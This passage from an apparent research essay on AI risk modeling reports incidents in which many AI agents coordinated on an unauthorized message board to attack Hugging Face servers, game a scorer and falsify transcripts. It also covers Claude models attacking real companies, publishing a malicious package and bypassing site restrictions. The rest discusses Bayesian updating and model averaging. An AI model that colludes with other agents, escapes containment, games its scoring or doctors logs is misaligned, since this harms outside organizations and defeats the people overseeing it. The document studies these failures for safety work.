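| Scale | A few agents had escaped separately, or one agent had created helpers | About 1,200 separate agents shared a board and about 700 joined the attack | Result of a missing link |
| Messaging | Agents had occasionally seen files that others left behind | Agents used several unauthorized channels | Missing mechanism |
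| Goals | Agents wanted to steal answers | Most wanted to learn how to fool the scorer | Known mechanism, underestimated |
| Sacrifice for peers | Not something Cotra had anticipated | Agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for others | Probably a missing mechanism |
| Log manipulation | Agents had not yet made sophisticated attempts to hide misbehavior | Agents falsified parts of about 7 percent of transcripts | Known mechanism, set too low |

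Messaging between agents is the clearest example of a missing failure mode, because a risk model that treats runs as separate does not account for one agent telling another what it has found. OpenAI believes the behavior spread from training that taught agents to cooperate through approved tools. METR notes reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents too, so the gap is unlikely to be unique to OpenAI.

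An analyst who adds the agents' influence on one another to the risk model has also explained the scale of the attack, and should not count scale as a separate discovery. Raising the estimate of how many agents misbehave at once could account for the number of attackers, but it would not easily explain the timing. About 20 percent of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack until one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. The share then climbed above 90 percent. If the agents had been deciding independently, a greater willingness to attack would have meant more attackers throughout, with no rush after a particular message. Something else that affected all the agents at once could also have caused a rush, but the transcripts show agents reading the news on the board and changing their plans.

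The agents' goals were closer to what people already knew. Researchers had documented reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score by unintended means, a decade earlier, and METR had found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests. Cotra's guess about stolen answers was also partly right. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, AI classifiers tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts. But the guess would have misled a developer about when agents stop. An agent that only wants the answer should have no reason to continue after getting it, but these agents had the answer days before they attacked Hugging Face.

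The agents' sacrifice of their own tasks is harder to classify. To learn how the scorer worked, the group needed volunteers to set traps that would send back information after the volunteers had submitted their work and shut down. Others tried to crash the software they were supposed to be attacking, to see whether a modified copy would replace it. One agent agreed to a risky experiment, promised to report back, and never did. Before July, METR had described a pattern of agents breaking rules to complete their own tasks, whereas these agents were giving theirs up. But many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances by looking at a flag, so they had little to lose. One with plenty of budget left reasoned that its own prospects were perhaps "already near zero" and that sacrifice was rational. Only 21 of the 100 sampled agents gave helping others as a reason for joining the attack.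 This kind of sacrifice is probably missing from risk models that assume each agent cares only about its own task, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for messaging.

METR's assessment already covered log manipulation. Its incident catalogue included a scale for deception, and METR had checked specifically for agents that erased evidence and found none. An analyst can therefore account for the July evidence by raising the existing estimate for log manipulation. How far to raise it depends partly on sharing between agents, since a few agents developed the falsification tools and then shared them on the board. The agents were also trying to fool an automated scorer, and in the cases that METR saw, they never gave deceiving people as their reason. But the same methods would have altered records that a human investigator relied on.

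### The case for an ordinary security failure

Some commentators think the focus on the agents is misplaced. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, published by the legal and security outlet Lawfare, Thallam (2026) argues that the recent failures at AI companies came from faulty test environments and that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented them. McKinney and Python (2026) take the same view in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They add that developers didn't notice most of the incidents until long afterward because of inadequate monitoring.

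Much of OpenAI's own account supports them. Many research workloads shared one login for the software repository by design, and the repository was not built to keep its users apart. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning but did not run them on these tests. On June 27, people knew about the message board and let the run continue. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also found that using the instructions and software that surround the models in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

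OpenAI had tested the environment, and the agents got out through flaws nobody had known about. This is only a partial defense, since security engineers use several layers of protection in case any one layer has an unknown flaw.

The security argument also complicates the claim that the risk model was missing a mechanism. If analysts group incidents by the safeguards that would stop them, the July attack may count as an ordinary escape. Cutting the agents off from every shared service would have stopped both a lone intruder and a group of 1,200. Monitoring each agent's reasoning would probably have stopped both too.

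Developers often decide how much containment a model needs by testing what one agent can do. METR believes the group reached several milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The traps that reported back after an agent had shut down would have been pointless without other agents to read the reports. A containment plan based on a single agent's abilities would therefore have been too weak, even if the developer had measured them accurately.

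Thallam is largely right about prevention, but the risk model was still incomplete. The developer could have blocked the message board without foreseeing it. But if the developer had weighed the drawbacks of blocking it against the modeled risk, it would have underestimated the benefit, because the model didn't account for agents working together.

### Anthropic's incidents

Thallam's description fits Anthropic's cases better. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, which made up three incidents, a Claude model got into the real systems of outside organizations. In these tests, Claude had to break into a fictional target. It was told it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between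 Anthropic and a contractor.

In the first incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and continued after recognizing that the system was real. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model had considered that the attack might be real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. In the third, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

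Anthropic describes no cooperation between runs. The incidents fit the hypothetical developer's pathway for an escaping agent, and an analyst can use them to update that pathway's estimated probability. Six in 141,006 runs is about 4 in 100,000. That rate averages over many kinds of test, so it would be far too low for an environment where someone had left the internet connection open.

Even here, the risk model may lack a variable. The invented pathway assumes that an agent tries to escape, but these agents mostly believed they were still contained. Training an agent not to escape does little good if it doesn't know it has escaped. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make an AI behave as its developers intend. It took a harsher view in September, after disclosing a fourth incident. *An alignment assessment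 of recent cybersecurity incidents* called the behavior misaligned because the AI models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

The July review covered only cybersecurity tests. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases from other work, some involving government websites. Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real sites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude filed 19 of the 20 visa applications on the State Department's live site in August, and that another test ended with a fabricated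 homicide report reaching the authorities in Philadelphia.

The visa applications show that a company can draw too narrow a lesson. By August, Anthropic knew that its models could mistake live systems for part of a test, but it had looked for the problem only where the models were supposed to be hacking. Filling in a form doesn't require hacking. A risk model that listed "agent attacks an outside system" would not obviously cover an agent that submits false information to one, although removing live internet access would stop both.

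### What the companies changed

Anthropic eventually adopted that safeguard. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

In August, OpenAI set out the broader changes it had made. It locked away the research model behind most of the attack, paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It started moving risky work into more isolated environments. It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. When the most severe alerts go off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule addresses the failure on June 27, when responders understood much of what was happening but left the run going.

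Two of the changes deal directly with the new mechanism. OpenAI is training its models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them, and its new environments should make it harder for agents to find one another. OpenAI is also teaching models to stop and report when a task is impossible, which might have kept many agents from looking for a workaround.

However, OpenAI's account gives no revised probability of catastrophe to go with the new safeguard. OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" and says that current models make loss-of-control incidents possible. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that safety experts took the attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. To use that capability rating in a risk model, someone would still have to convert it into a probability.

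Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra went further and said that, compared with the cheating publicly known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover that would begin inside an AI company. Cotra also thought that the most advanced agents could probably set up a hidden rogue deployment within another six months. These are informed judgments about how close such a takeover is and how fast AI is moving toward it, but nobody could compare them with a risk ceiling.

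METR's conclusion from the spring is also awkward to revise, but in this case because the attack hardly contradicts it. METR had said that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments and that these would soon become more robust. Training for the model behind most of the attack began in May or later, after the period METR had assessed. The attack also did not test METR's claim that agents could not withstand a determined effort to shut them down, because OpenAI made no such effort until July 19. A conclusion that broad can remain unchanged even when an incident reveals a new mechanism. METR tentatively plans to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

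## Why Bayesian updating cannot learn a mechanism the model lacks

After the July attack, OpenAI changed its safeguards but gave no new numerical estimate of the risk. Bayesian updating can produce such an estimate when a near-miss follows a pathway already in the risk model. If the model lacks the pathway, the analyst has to add it before updating, and philosophers and economists disagree about what rules should govern that addition.

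### A zero that no evidence can move

Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H after the analyst has seen evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if H were true. To find P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, the analyst multiplies each listed hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and adds up the results:

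P(E) = P(H₁)P(E | H₁) + … + P(H_N)P(E | H_N)

If a hypothesis H has a prior probability of zero, the numerator in Bayes' rule is zero, and so is the posterior, however well H explains the evidence. The next update also starts from zero.

The hypothetical developer wrote in its record of exclusions that copies of an agent cannot pass messages between test environments. Taken literally, this gives "copies can pass messages" a probability of zero, and updating would not raise it no matter how many messages the developer intercepted. If the developer had never thought about messages, it would have no such hypothesis to update. Updating fails in both cases, but Schipper (2025) points out in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* that the two states of mind lead to different bets. Someone who gives an event zero probability would stake everything against it, whereas someone who has never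 thought of the event acts as if neither it nor its opposite could happen.

Under Cromwell's rule, statisticians assign probabilities of zero and one only to logical falsehoods and logical truths. A developer that followed this rule would have given a small probability to messages between copies, but the rule cannot be applied to a hypothesis that nobody has stated.

*Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* (Derbyshire, 2026) repeats an example in which a woman believes that an urn holds only red and black balls. She updates her estimate of the share of red balls with each draw, until she draws a yellow one. All her hypotheses rule out a yellow ball, so P(E) is zero and applying Bayes' theorem would mean dividing by zero. She has to start again with a new list of hypotheses, but at least she can tell that something is wrong. More often, the listed hypotheses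 give the surprising evidence some small probability, so the calculation goes through as usual without exposing the problem.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that the central limitation of current AI risk analysis is that analysts cannot complete the set of catastrophes to which they would assign probabilities. They propose that some teams write detailed catastrophe scenarios while insurance underwriters separately estimate how likely and how costly each one is. The writers would imagine the new hypotheses before the underwriters assigned probabilities to them.

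### Growing confident in the least bad option

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives an example of how updating can go wrong without any visible failure. A food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that 1 percent of dishes are infected in a kitchen that takes the required precautions and 20 percent in a kitchen that doesn't. All five dishes test positive, which has a chance of 1 in 10 billion in a careful kitchen and about 3 in 10,000 in a careless one.

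Each positive result is 20 times as likely in a careless kitchen, so five of them multiply the odds by 20⁵, or 3.2 million. If the inspector started with even odds, she is now more than 99.9999 percent sure that the kitchen is careless. Yet five positives out of five would be very rare even in a careless kitchen. Her test strips may be contaminated, which would make every dish test positive. If they are, further testing would only make her more confident in the wrong answer. After ten positives, the odds would be about 10 trillion to one.

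This happens because updating compares the listed hypotheses only with one another. Suppose that the observations are independent and that q(y) is the true frequency of each possible result y. The misfit of a hypothesis H can be measured by

D(q, H) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / P(y | H)]

which is zero if H predicts the true frequencies exactly and grows as its predictions get worse. After n observations, the logarithm of the odds favoring H₁ over H₂ has changed by roughly

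n × [D(q, H₂) − D(q, H₁)]

The relative probability of two hypotheses depends only on the difference between their misfits, so the odds favoring the one with the smaller misfit grow exponentially, even if both fit badly. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk proved more generally that, under certain technical conditions, the probability in a wrong model concentrates on whichever of its hypotheses has the smallest misfit.

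The invented developer could make the same mistake with its simple statistical model, which treats the copies of an agent as independent. Suppose the copies actually act together, so that in one run out of 40, four of the ten copies try, and in the other runs none do. After 4,000 runs, the developer has seen 400 attempts among 40,000 copies. Updating then puts the chance of an attempt at 1 in 100 per copy, with a 95 percent range of roughly 0.9 to 1.1 percent.

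That average is correct, but the model still implies that four or more copies will try in the same run only about twice in a million runs. The developer has seen this happen in 100 of 4,000 runs. So although the estimate of the average has become very precise, the prediction that matters for safety is too low by a factor of more than 10,000. No amount of updating would reveal this problem, but a predictive check that compares predicted and observed clusters would.

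### The catch-all hypothesis

The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed a remedy in 1970. The analyst adds a catch-all hypothesis, that none of the explanations stated so far is true, and gives it a probability above zero. When someone thinks of a new explanation, the analyst separates it from the catch-all and gives it part of the catch-all's probability, a step the philosopher John Earman called "shaving off". The new explanation then has a prior above zero, so updating can proceed.

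The trouble comes when the analyst tries to calculate anything. With a catch-all, the probability of the evidence becomes

P(E) = P(H₁)P(E | H₁) + … + P(H_N)P(E | H_N) + τx

where τ is the prior of the catch-all and x is the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true. Nobody can say what x is. "The strips are contaminated" predicts five positive tests with certainty, but "something I haven't thought of" makes no particular prediction, because it covers every explanation that the inspector has missed.

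The result can depend entirely on the choice of x. Suppose the inspector gives the catch-all a prior of 1 percent and splits the rest equally between the two kinds of kitchen.

| Assumed chance of five positives if the catch-all is true | Probability of the catch-all after the tests |
|---|---|
| 1 (certain) | 98 percent |
| 1 in 32 (every sequence of results equally likely) | 66 percent |
| 1 in a million | Less than 0.01 percent |

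The inspector has no evidence for preferring one row to another. She can still compare the listed hypotheses with each other, because the unknown terms cancel when she divides one probability by another, but those comparisons had already misled her.

The prior τ is hardly easier to choose, and Shimony advised against giving it a number. De Canson (2024) collects similar complaints from other philosophers in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, including Wesley Salmon's about the "utter intractability" of the catch-all's probability. People who guess will probably guess too low. Derbyshire explains that someone asked for the chance of being delayed tomorrow tends to give a lower figure than the sum of their figures for oversleeping, traffic, meeting a friend on the way and so on. A catch-all also groups many possibilities together, and nobody can list them separately to check the estimate.

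Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, doubt that an "everything else" hypothesis makes sense from the point of view of the person using it. Defining it would seem to require access to the full set of possibilities, including some that the person, by assumption, cannot put into words. But they admit that this objection may prove too much, since people have opinions about plenty of things they can't define precisely.

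De Canson argues that catch-alls are not defective and that standard Bayesianism handles new ideas well with them. On this view, a person who thinks of a new possibility has learned to distinguish things that were previously lumped together. Another de Canson paper, *On Algebra Relativisation*, answers Steele and Stefánsson directly, arguing that their alternative, in which the set of possibilities contains only what the person is aware of, faces insurmountable difficulties. A risk analyst could accept all of this and still not know what number to assign to the catch-all.

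### Measuring surprise instead of probability

The economist G. L. S. Shackle wanted a "residual hypothesis", something like a catch-all, but thought it could not work with probabilities because the probabilities of competing hypotheses must add up to one. If the analyst gives the residual too little probability, it will not have enough for later discoveries, and the analyst will have to take probability from hypotheses that may have nothing to do with them.

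Shackle replaced probability with potential surprise. People rate how surprised they would be if something happened, from zero for an event they see no obstacle to, up to a maximum, say 10, for one that seems impossible. Unlike probabilities, the ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total. The invented developer could rate "a catastrophe by a mechanism we haven't listed" at 2. After finding the notes, it could rate "copies cooperate to cause a catastrophe" at 1 without changing any other rating.

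Derbyshire recommends the method for risk analysis, where missing scenarios are an old problem. In 1981 Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick imagined a critic who would never trust a risk analysis because of the scenarios it had missed. They suggested assigning a probability to a residual category, but acknowledged that it was unclear what that probability should be. Shackle's ratings don't require one, and asking what stands in the way of an outcome might well help a team notice gaps in its list. However, the ratings are purely subjective, and the developer cannot add a surprise of 2 to a modeled risk of 4 in 10,000 or compare the result with its risk ceiling.

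### Keeping the old ratios

Other theorists keep probability and add a rule for what to do when someone becomes aware of a new possibility. The best-known rule comes from the economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. In ordinary updating, evidence eliminates some possibilities and the survivors gain probability in proportion to what they already had. Karni and Vierø run this process backward. New possibilities appear, and the old ones give up probability in proportion. For any two old possibilities A and B,

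P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

where P⁺ is the probability after the discovery. Someone who thought A twice as likely as B should still think so.

Karni and Vierø apply the rule both to outcomes nobody had conceived of and to newly discovered links between familiar things. One of their examples of such a link is a mechanism that French doctors in Panama missed. The doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, but mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease but did not imagine that one contributed to the other. The notes between copies are similar, since the developer knew that its agents shared a file store and that someone might alter its code.

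The argument for the rule is that people should not change their opinions without a new reason. Ordinary updating also follows this principle, because it keeps the relative probabilities of the surviving possibilities the same.

Wenmackers and Romeijn's open-minded Bayesianism combines the same rule with a catch-all. Their food inspector usually ignores the catch-all and calculates her probabilities assuming that the truth is on her list. When she thinks of contaminated strips, she takes that hypothesis out of the catch-all, decides what prior it should have had at the start, and calculates how well it would have predicted the results she already has. If all three hypotheses get equal priors, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen with working strips. A careless kitchen with working strips is still 3.2 million times as probable as a careful kitchen with working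 strips.

Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that their method yields only beliefs that depend on a supposition. That may be fine for comparing scientific theories, but it is a serious limitation for a developer whose risk ceiling applies to total risk.

Letting old evidence count in favor of a hypothesis invented to explain it is also risky. Standard Bayesianism guarantees that, once the true hypothesis is on the list, a person's predictions will come to match its predictions with enough data. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that the original proposal loses this guarantee, because an endless supply of false hypotheses, each tailored to past data, can keep the predictions from ever matching. The paper restores a version of the guarantee by preventing new hypotheses from gaining an advantage from data that came before them. The invented developer should therefore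 not count the notes as a successful prediction by a pathway that its analysts wrote after reading them.

### Where the ratios should change

The food inspector's case poses a problem for the rule. If the strips are contaminated, the test results are not evidence about the kitchen. Assuming contamination is equally likely in both kinds of kitchen, the inspector's confidence that this one is careless should fall from near certainty back to about 50 percent, and the ratio between "careless" and "careful" should fall from 3.2 million to about one. The ratio stays fixed only if she adds "and the strips work" to both old hypotheses.

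Steele and Stefánsson give counterexamples of this kind. In one, you see your partner entering your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they might be planning a surprise birthday party for you. You hadn't thought of that, and it makes an affair less likely relative to the two just being warm friends. In another, you are wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, and it occurs to you that the language might be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner prefers simple films, and you associate simple language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely than before.

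A defender of the rule could say that each case has two steps, first a growth in awareness that preserves the ratios and then learning that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing in these cases prompts a second step. They conclude that the rule holds when the new possibility is not evidence about how the old ones compare, but that it is not a general requirement of rationality.

*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2021) raises a different difficulty with a pair of cases. In one, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and give each of them a 50 percent chance of being the singer. Then you realize that there might be another tenant. Bob and the landlord should remain equally likely to be the singer, so the probability that the singer is a tenant goes up.

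In the other case, someone is about to toss a fair coin that you believe has a lion on the tails side. You learn that some of these coins have Stonehenge there instead. Heads and tails should remain equally likely, so the probability of a lion goes down. The two cases have the same formal structure. You start with two equally likely options, one of which has two descriptions ("Bob" and "a tenant", or "lion" and "tails"), and you discover that the broader description can be true when the narrower one is false. Yet in the first case the narrower description keeps its ratio to the other option, and in the second the broader one does. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule will give the right answer in both. She thinks the answer depends on unconscious attitudes people already had toward the new possibility, which show up in how surprised they would be to learn that it was true.

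Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that people should first settle which of their old propositions correspond to which new ones, and only then apply the rule. Reverse Bayesianism can handle Mahtani's cases if it starts from the results of that first step. This seems right, but it moves the difficulty to the first step, and Roussos gives only a partial account of how to do it. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) work on a more general version of the rule, in which a discovery can also rule out possibilities that people had taken seriously.

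Schipper asks why anyone should keep the old probability ratios after learning that the basis for them was incomplete, and shows that even slight doubt can break the rule of keeping them. Suppose a person has 90 percent confidence in one set of probabilities and 10 percent in another, and always uses the set they trust most. A discovery might split the first set into ten more detailed versions with 9 percent each. The person would then switch to the second set, still at 10 percent, and the ratios would change even though the person had learned nothing against the first set. Someone who averaged over all the sets instead of using one at a time would not make this jump.

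### A new pathway in the invented model

Suppose the invented developer adds a fourth pathway, in which copies of an agent cause a catastrophe by working together to alter the company's code. The developer's experts put the yearly probability at 3 in 10,000. Reverse Bayesianism multiplies the probability of every old possibility, including no catastrophe, by the same factor, 1 − 0.0003 = 0.9997. For simplicity, at most one pathway in the table leads to a catastrophe in any year.

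| Outcome (invented) | Before, per 10,000 | After, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Biological weapon | 2 | 1.9994 |
| 2. Escape from the test environment | 1 | 0.9997 |
| 3. Theft of the AI system | 1 | 0.9997 |
| 4. Cooperation between copies | Not listed | 3 |
| No catastrophe | 9,996 | 9,993.0012 |
| Modeled risk | 4 | 6.9988 |

The modeled risk rises from 4 to almost exactly 7 in 10,000, and the old estimates are practically unchanged. This is the no-spillover result, in which a new pathway adds its own probability to the modeled risk without changing the rest of the model. It occurs because "no catastrophe" held nearly all of the probability before the pathway was added, so nearly all of the new pathway's probability comes from there.

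Mahtani's problem arises here but makes almost no difference. Before the discovery, "no catastrophe" and "none of the three pathways" described the same thing. If "none of the three pathways" should keep its ratio to the old pathways, as tails does with heads, the modeled risk is exactly 7 in 10,000 instead of 6.9988. The choice would matter with larger probabilities. If the old pathways added up to 40 percent and the new one had 30 percent, the total would be 58 percent if "no catastrophe" kept its ratio and 70 percent if "none of the three pathways" did.

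The developer is still under its ceiling of 10 in 10,000, but only because its experts chose 3 in 10,000 as the new probability. Anything above about 6 in 10,000 would have put it over. Reverse Bayesianism fixes the ratios among the old probabilities but does not set the new one. Wenmackers and Romeijn likewise leave the new prior to considerations outside their theory. The rules for growing awareness therefore settle the part of the calculation that hardly affects the decision, and the new probability, which determines it, has to come from elsewhere.

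The no-spillover result is correct only if learning of the new mechanism provides no evidence about the old ones. The developer must give each of the first three pathways the same probability whether or not copies can exchange notes. That is plausible for a criminal group making a biological weapon, whose chances have little to do with the developer's file store. It is much less plausible for an agent escaping from its test environment. The developer got its 1 in 100 figures for the barrier and the monitor by testing one agent at a time, and copies that share what they learn may be better at getting past both. The rule for preserving ratios cannot determine whether, or how far, the escape estimate should change, because that depends on what the tests assumed.

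## Averaging across rival risk models

The hypothetical developer needs a probability for its new pathway, and it doesn't know whether to change its estimate for an escaping agent. Other organizations' risk models might help with both. Suppose an outside evaluator and an insurer have each modeled the catastrophes that the developer's agents could cause, using different pathways and links between them. The developer could rely on whichever of the three models it trusts most, or it could combine them.

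The standard way to combine rival risk models is Bayesian model averaging. The analyst gives each model a weight, shifts weight toward the models that made the observed data more probable, and takes the weighted average of their answers. In *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, Draper (1995) argues that analysts who pick a single best model are often overconfident because they treat its structure as certain. In *Bayesian model averaging*, Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) report that averaging improved predictions of new data in their examples.

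### The calculation

Let Δ be the quantity of interest, such as whether a catastrophe happens this year, let y be the data, and let M₁ to M_K be the models. The averaged answer is

p(Δ | y) = p(Δ | M₁, y) p(M₁ | y) + … + p(Δ | M_K, y) p(M_K | y)

and the weight of each model after the data is

p(M_k | y) = p(y | M_k) p(M_k) / [p(y | M₁) p(M₁) + … + p(y | M_K) p(M_K)]

This is Bayes' theorem with whole models in place of single hypotheses. To find p(y | M_k), the probability of the data under a model, the analyst averages over that model's unknown numbers θ_k:

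p(y | M_k) = ∫ p(y | θ_k, M_k) p(θ_k | M_k) dθ_k

Now suppose an agent gets through the barrier around its test environment and the monitor shuts it down. The developer's model gives the barrier a 1 in 100 chance of failing during the year, so it gives this near-miss a probability of about 0.01. The evaluator's model includes more ways through the barrier, and the insurer's model assumes that agents learn from failed attempts, so both give the near-miss a higher probability.

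| Risk model (invented) | Weight before | Catastrophes per 10,000 years | Probability of the near-miss | Weight × probability | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's | 0.7 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.26 |
| Evaluator's | 0.2 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.37 |
| Insurer's | 0.1 | 30 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.37 |

Before the near-miss, the average is 0.7 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 7.8 in 10,000, which is under the ceiling of 10. The products in the fifth column add up to 0.027, and dividing each by that total gives the new weights. These weights raise the average to about 16 in 10,000, well over the ceiling. For brevity, the example keeps each model's catastrophe probability fixed, but a full calculation would also update those probabilities after the near-miss.

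The result is sensitive to the near-miss probabilities. If the evaluator's model had given a probability of 0.015 and the insurer's 0.02, the average would have risen only to 9.8, leaving the developer under its ceiling. All three teams should therefore write down these probabilities before an incident, when nobody knows which figures would be convenient.

Draper also shows how to separate two sources of uncertainty in the averaged answer. If model k has weight w_k, mean μ_k and variance σ_k², and μ is the overall mean, then

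total variance = Σ w_k σ_k² + Σ w_k (μ_k − μ)²

The first sum is the average uncertainty within the models, and the second is the disagreement between them. An analyst who uses only one model sets the second sum to zero. In the invented example, the near-miss increases the disagreement from a standard deviation of about 8 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000.

### Two tests on real decisions

Draper used the method to estimate how likely cold was to damage the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster rocket joints on the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after a cold-weather launch in January 1986. The forecast temperature was 31°F, and none of the 23 earlier flights had launched below 53°F. Draper initially gave six models equal weight, including one that assumed temperature made no difference, as some people involved in the launch decision had believed. The data from the earlier flights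 cut that model's weight from 17 percent to 0.5 percent.

The averaged probability of damage to a joint's main O-ring was 88 percent, the same as in an earlier analysis that used a single model, but the 90 percent range widened from 50–100 percent to 33–100 percent. Data from ordinary conditions were enough to rule out one bad model, but not to show which of the other five to trust in extreme conditions. Those five were almost indistinguishable at the temperatures where shuttles had flown, but at 31°F their average estimates ran from 54 to 97 percent.

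The second test was less successful. In 1980 a working group at Stanford University forecast oil prices with ten economic models and twelve scenarios for supply, demand and growth. For 1986, the ten models averaged about $39 a barrel under the main scenario, and the spread between them implied a 90 percent range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. When Draper included all twelve scenarios and allowed for error in each forecast, the range became much wider, with a 1 percent chance of a price below about $14. The actual price was still a surprise, but planners using this wider range would have hedged more. Draper chose the scenario weights after the price was known, though other weights gave similar results.

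The ten oil models agreed too closely partly because the group had given them all the same assumptions. One of the neglected scenarios resembled what happened, so Draper could widen the range using possibilities the group had already written down. Widening the range this way can't account for a mechanism missing from every model and scenario.

### When every model gives the near-miss zero

If the evaluator and the insurer had also never considered notes between copies of an agent, all three models would give the notes a probability of zero. Each new weight would then be zero divided by zero, so the average would be undefined, just as the result was with a single model.

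The result can be just as unhelpful if only one model allows for the notes. Suppose the insurer's model has a vague entry for "unexpected cooperation" that gives the notes a probability of one in a million. The insurer's weight then rises to 1, and the average becomes the insurer's estimate of 30 in 10,000, however poor the rest of the model is.

Analysts can't avoid this by including every possible model. In Draper's example, ten yes-or-no observations can come out in 1,024 sequences. A model is any way of dividing probability among those sequences, so the set of all models has more than 1,000 dimensions, and ten observations cannot narrow it down. Analysts have to exclude most possible models before they start, and Draper advises them to keep those that are plausible and would lead to different conclusions. Draper also considers a catch-all, but concludes that the problem of how much probability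 to give it "has no solution".

### Whether the true model is in the set

In their 1994 book *Bayesian Theory*, the statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith distinguished cases by where the true model lies. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, use three categories:

- **M-closed:** One of the candidate models is true, but nobody knows which.
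- **M-complete:** The true model is outside the set, and analysts use the simpler candidates because they are easier to compute or explain.
- **M-open:** Analysts know that the true model is outside the set, but they cannot write it down.

Bayesian model averaging is designed for the M-closed case, in which one of the candidate models is true. In the M-complete and M-open cases, enough data puts nearly all the weight on whichever model has the smallest misfit, as also happens with single hypotheses. AI risk modeling is M-open, since no team claims to have listed every route to catastrophe and nobody could supply the full list.

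Another weakness of averaging is that a model's weight can depend heavily on how wide a range its builders allowed for its unknown numbers. In an example from Yao and colleagues, an analyst expects a number to be near zero, give or take 10. Changing that to give or take 100 hardly affects the estimate, but it cuts the model's weight about tenfold. In one of their simulations, this problem made Bayesian model averaging perform poorly even though the true model was among those being averaged.

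The other weakness is that near-copies of a model each get their own weight. With equal weights, the developer's, evaluator's and insurer's models average 14.7 in 10,000. If three other companies then adapt the developer's model with only cosmetic changes, and all six models get equal weights, the average falls to 9.3, which is under the ceiling, even though nobody has learned anything about the risk.

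### Stacking

Yao and colleagues recommend stacking, which doesn't assume that any of the models is true. The analyst removes one observation, fits each model to the rest, and records the probability that each model gives to the missing observation. After repeating this for every observation, the analyst chooses the weights that would have made the combined predictions as good as possible. In symbols, the weights maximize

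(1/n) Σᵢ log [w₁ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, M₁) + … + w_K p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, M_K)]

where n is the number of observations, y₋ᵢ is all the data except observation i, and the weights are zero or more and add up to one.

An invented example shows how stacking differs from Bayesian model averaging. One model puts the chance of a security alarm on any given day at 10 percent, and another puts it at 50 percent. Alarms then occur on 30 of 100 days. The data are more than 1,000 times as probable under the 50 percent model, so Bayesian model averaging gives that model almost all the weight and predicts alarms on about half of future days. Stacking gives each model half the weight and predicts alarms on 30 percent of days, which matches the data. Adding a near-copy of a model also does little harm in stacking, because the analyst could already make almost the same predictions without it.

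Stacking scores models on observed outcomes, and no AI catastrophe has been observed. Suppose the developer uses ten years without a catastrophe as its data. The model that gave catastrophe the lowest probability then scores best, so stacking puts all the weight on the developer's own model and returns 4 in 10,000. But ten years without a catastrophe are almost no evidence about events this rare. Bayesian model averaging handles those years more sensibly, moving the average only from 7.8 to 7.7. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that stacking weights are unstable in very small samples. An analyst could keep the weights close to their starting values, but those values would then mostly determine the answer.

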